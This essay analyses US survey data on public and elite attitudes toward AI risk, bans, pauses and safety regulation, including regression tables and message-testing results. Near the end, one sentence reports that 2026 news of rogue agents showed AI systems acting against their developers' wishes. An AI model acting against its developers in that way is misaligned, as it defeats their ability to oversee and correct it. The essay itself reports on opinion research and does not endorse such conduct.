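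Most people in the United States now distrust the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none, and only 3% had a lot. This distrust could help explain why so many people want independent standards. It is less useful for explaining why some want more drastic measures than others, since most people on both sides must share it.

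### Which traits still matter

Bullock and colleagues also used their model to show whether traits affect policy views only through risk and trust. This table gives the coefficients for support for bans as they added each set of attitudes to the model.

| Trait | Traits only | With trust | With trust and perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | +0.17 | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| Age | +0.07 | +0.01 (ns) | +0.08 |
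| Conservatism | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.04 (ns) |
| Income | +0.07 | +0.09 | +0.06 (ns) |
| Education | 0.00 (ns) | 0.00 (ns) | +0.01 (ns) |

Sex and age still predict support for bans in the full model. Women were somewhat more supportive than men who saw the same risk in AI and trusted it equally. The gap is 0.22 standard deviations, which is twice the coefficient because about half the sample were women.

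The changes between columns also show how each trait is related to perceived risk. When a regression adds perceived risk, the coefficient of a trait changes from b₁ to b₂, and the link between the trait and perceived risk, among people alike on everything else in the model, is

$$\gamma = \frac{b_1 - b_2}{\beta_R}$$

For age, this gives (0.01 − 0.08)/0.59, or about −0.12. Older people saw slightly less risk in AI than younger people with the same levels of trust, but they supported bans more. For women, the result is zero. Their lower trust accounts for about a third of their extra support for bans, and perceived risk adds nothing further.

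Conservatives, by contrast, saw slightly more risk (γ = 0.10), which accounts for most of their extra support for bans in 2023. Republicans were still the more worried party that year, but by March 2026 Democrats were more worried by about half a standard deviation. If perceived risk still affects support as much as it did in 2023, that gap alone would make Democrats about 0.3 standard deviations more supportive of bans (0.5 × 0.59).

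The effect of exposure to AI is less clear. In the model that includes only traits, people who had more contact with AI or news about it were less supportive of slowing it down (−0.16). The full model's published coefficient is +0.16, but this is probably a copying error, because the coefficient and its test statistic are identical to those for trust in government, and a nearly identical model gives −0.03. People with more exposure seem to be less supportive of a slowdown mainly because they trust AI more.

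### Traits that predict policy views directly

An older survey also found that support for a pause doesn't depend on expecting a catastrophe. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) surveyed 2,444 American adults for the think tank Rethink Priorities on 14 April 2023, soon after an open letter called for a pause on some AI research. They estimated that 51% of adults supported such a pause and 25% opposed it, but only 28% worried about AI at least a fair amount in daily life. So at least 23% of adults, nearly half of the pause's supporters, backed it without worrying that much.

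The oldest respondents supported a pause most, although older people were less likely to think AI could cause human extinction or become more intelligent than people. Women also supported a pause more than men did, but were more sceptical that AI would surpass human intelligence. General caution seems to explain both patterns better than fear of a takeover does.

Elsey and Moss found that, among people of the same age, sex and politics, those who thought AI more likely to cause extinction within 50 years were more supportive of a pause. They also tended to favour a federal agency for AI, similar to the one that approves drugs, but this link was not robust. Seventy percent of adults supported such an agency, so fear of extinction may matter more for drastic measures than for ordinary regulation.

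Politics showed the opposite pattern. Democrats favoured a federal agency more than Republicans did, but the parties did not differ on a pause. One possible explanation is that Republicans who fear AI still dislike new government agencies, while the pause proposed in the open letter could be voluntary.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports a similar political difference in a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults about AI systems with experiences of their own, such as pleasure and pain. Respondents who were more right-wing were less supportive of regulating such systems immediately and more inclined to want governments to do nothing. Those who were more religious were more supportive of both immediate regulation and a ban. Frequent users of generative AI were more opposed to a ban.

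Overall, 66% of the public wanted immediate regulation of these systems, but 31% wanted a ban and 41% opposed one. The researchers treated the links with traits as exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests. Each person rated only half of the policy statements, so about 360 people rated each one. With so few ratings, a weak link could appear or disappear by chance.

People might also support these policies without fearing for humanity. Some might want to ban AI that can suffer in order to protect the AI, and religious people may object to creating artificial minds on moral grounds. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* acknowledges that the survey couldn't separate concern for humans from concern for the AI. More religious AI researchers were more likely to want governments to encourage the development of such systems, so religiosity isn't always associated with support for restrictions.

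Local politicians also differ by party more on AI policy than on AI's dangers. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 elected officials in 2022 and about 500 in 2023. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations on most questions about AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were more supportive of regulation.

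| Officials' views | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI should be regulated: all officials | 56% | 74% |
| The same: Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| The same: Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's impact up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Pessimism and support for regulation rose by about the same amount after the release of ChatGPT, as one would expect if concern leads to support. The figures don't show whether the same officials changed their minds on both, and other events could have affected either. Support rose most among Republicans, which narrowed the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16. People who dislike regulation can evidently still support it when they become more worried about a technology.

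Lundgren and Tallberg found no effect of ideology on support for regulating AI. This need not contradict the American results. They measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, and they estimated a single effect for all seven countries, so a difference specific to American parties could be averaged out. They also found that among people who saw the same risk, those who correctly answered three factual questions about AI were more supportive of regulation than those who knew less, so knowledge can raise support for rules without raising concern.

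### What happens when safety has a cost

People give up nothing by agreeing to a safety rule in a poll. Quinnipiac's question mentioned slower development, but respondents may not have connected this with anything they would lose, such as a better medical test or a pay rise. An 86% majority could shrink once companies or politicians who oppose the rule describe these losses.

In an experiment within Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, each participant compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and had to choose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

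Proposals that aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than those that aimed at innovation, or roughly 56% to 44%. This understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, and each aim then wins half the time by definition. If p is the share of choices that safety won when the aims differed, then

$$0.43 \times 0.50 + 0.57\,p = 0.56$$

This gives p ≈ 0.61. People chose safety over innovation about three times out of five, a clear preference but a far smaller majority than 86%. The preference was stronger among people who saw AI as riskier or less predictable, so concern still matters when safety means giving up some innovation. The experiment covered only ordinary and military uses, so it can't show how people would choose if the rules were meant to prevent an AI takeover.

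Another reason to discount very high support for regulation is that many people seem to like the idea of regulating AI without caring much what the regulation does. Participants also rated each proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and even proposals that aimed at innovation or left the rules to technology companies averaged above the midpoint.

American politicians mention competition with China more than any other trade-off of safety policy. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters still preferred careful development.

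An international agreement could in theory remove this trade-off by slowing both leading AI powers at once. But Lundgren and Tallberg found that Chinese participants preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference, while people in the other five countries favoured international rules. Chinese participants were also the only group without a statistically significant preference for safety over innovation (p = 0.072). They may have felt less free to criticise official policy, but strong American support for slowing down doesn't guarantee the same in China.

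### From opinion to action

People who support a policy don't always act on it. Trippenbach and colleagues tested which dangers would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 people messages on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. There were three messages on each theme.

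Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. A simple way to score such choices is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times chosen as most compelling} - \text{times chosen as least compelling}}{\text{times shown}}$$

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups but did a little better among people aged 18–24, coming fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a danger that usually involves misuse, did better than those about existential risk, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants.

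Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. This could explain why concern about losing control had not produced a mass movement, even though around 60% of respondents in several polls shared it.

The method may make existential risk look weaker than it is. Every set has one winner and one loser, so the scores of all 18 messages average zero and some theme has to finish below average. Warnings about extinction could therefore finish last and still move people. Each theme's score also rests on only three messages, so one message can change it considerably. Mental health would have scored about zero without one unpopular message about an AI therapist.

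The researchers also had a stake in the result. They work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they argue openly in their paper for mobilising the public to demand regulation. An earlier Seismic survey had identified jobs and children as promising themes, and the October test confirmed that choice. In their favour, they take existential risk seriously and expected the finding to surprise others who do.

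People can also more easily call a message compelling than act on it. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. People may therefore rate a message about jobs as the most compelling, yet few may sign a petition after reading it. The best test would randomly assign people different messages and count how many sign after each one.

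The results may also be out of date. In 2026, news of rogue agents gave the public real examples of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes. If existential risk scored badly because people couldn't picture it, it should score better in a new test.

### Does it matter who is worried?

One view is that the breadth of concern matters more than who holds it. The public favours safety standards by 86% to 9%, so a politician who supports them risks little. Elsey and Moss found more support than opposition for a pause in every group they examined, and by 2023 most local officials in both parties wanted AI regulated. Campaigners would also gain little from looking for the most worried kind of person, because traits predict concern weakly. Even a trait that correlated with concern at 0.20 would, through concern, correlate with support for bans at only about 0.12 (0.20 × 0.59).

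The opposing view is that policy depends on how much people care and how well they organise. Suppose that 2% of the 86% who support safety standards would change their vote over the issue, compared with 20% of the 9% who oppose them. Those supporters would make up 1.7% of the electorate, and those opponents 1.8%. The 2% and 20% are invented, but the example is realistic because AI is a low priority for voters. In Jain's poll, only 6% put it among their top two issues. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that elites and institutions largely determine policy on issues the public ranks low. They also note that new political groups in the United States are funding candidates who oppose AI regulation.

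Elites may also want something different from the public. Lundgren and Tallberg compared elite respondents, who had high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, with everyone else. The elites had a weaker preference for safety over innovation, although they were keener for governments rather than companies to write the rules.

Recent American experience fits the second view better. At the end of October 2026, a month after Quinnipiac's poll, Mousicos reported that the United States still had no federal AI law and that the Trump administration had largely backed away from regulation. Broad support may still matter if a serious accident makes AI a priority, because politicians would then know which way most voters lean.

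If parties decide policy, the traits that matter most are those that separate one party's voters from the other's. Women's greater support for bans has little political effect as long as both parties compete for women's votes. A gap in concern between Democrats and Republicans matters more, because each party's leaders answer mainly to their own voters. This gap has grown since 2025, which could make safety policy harder to pass even if average concern keeps rising.
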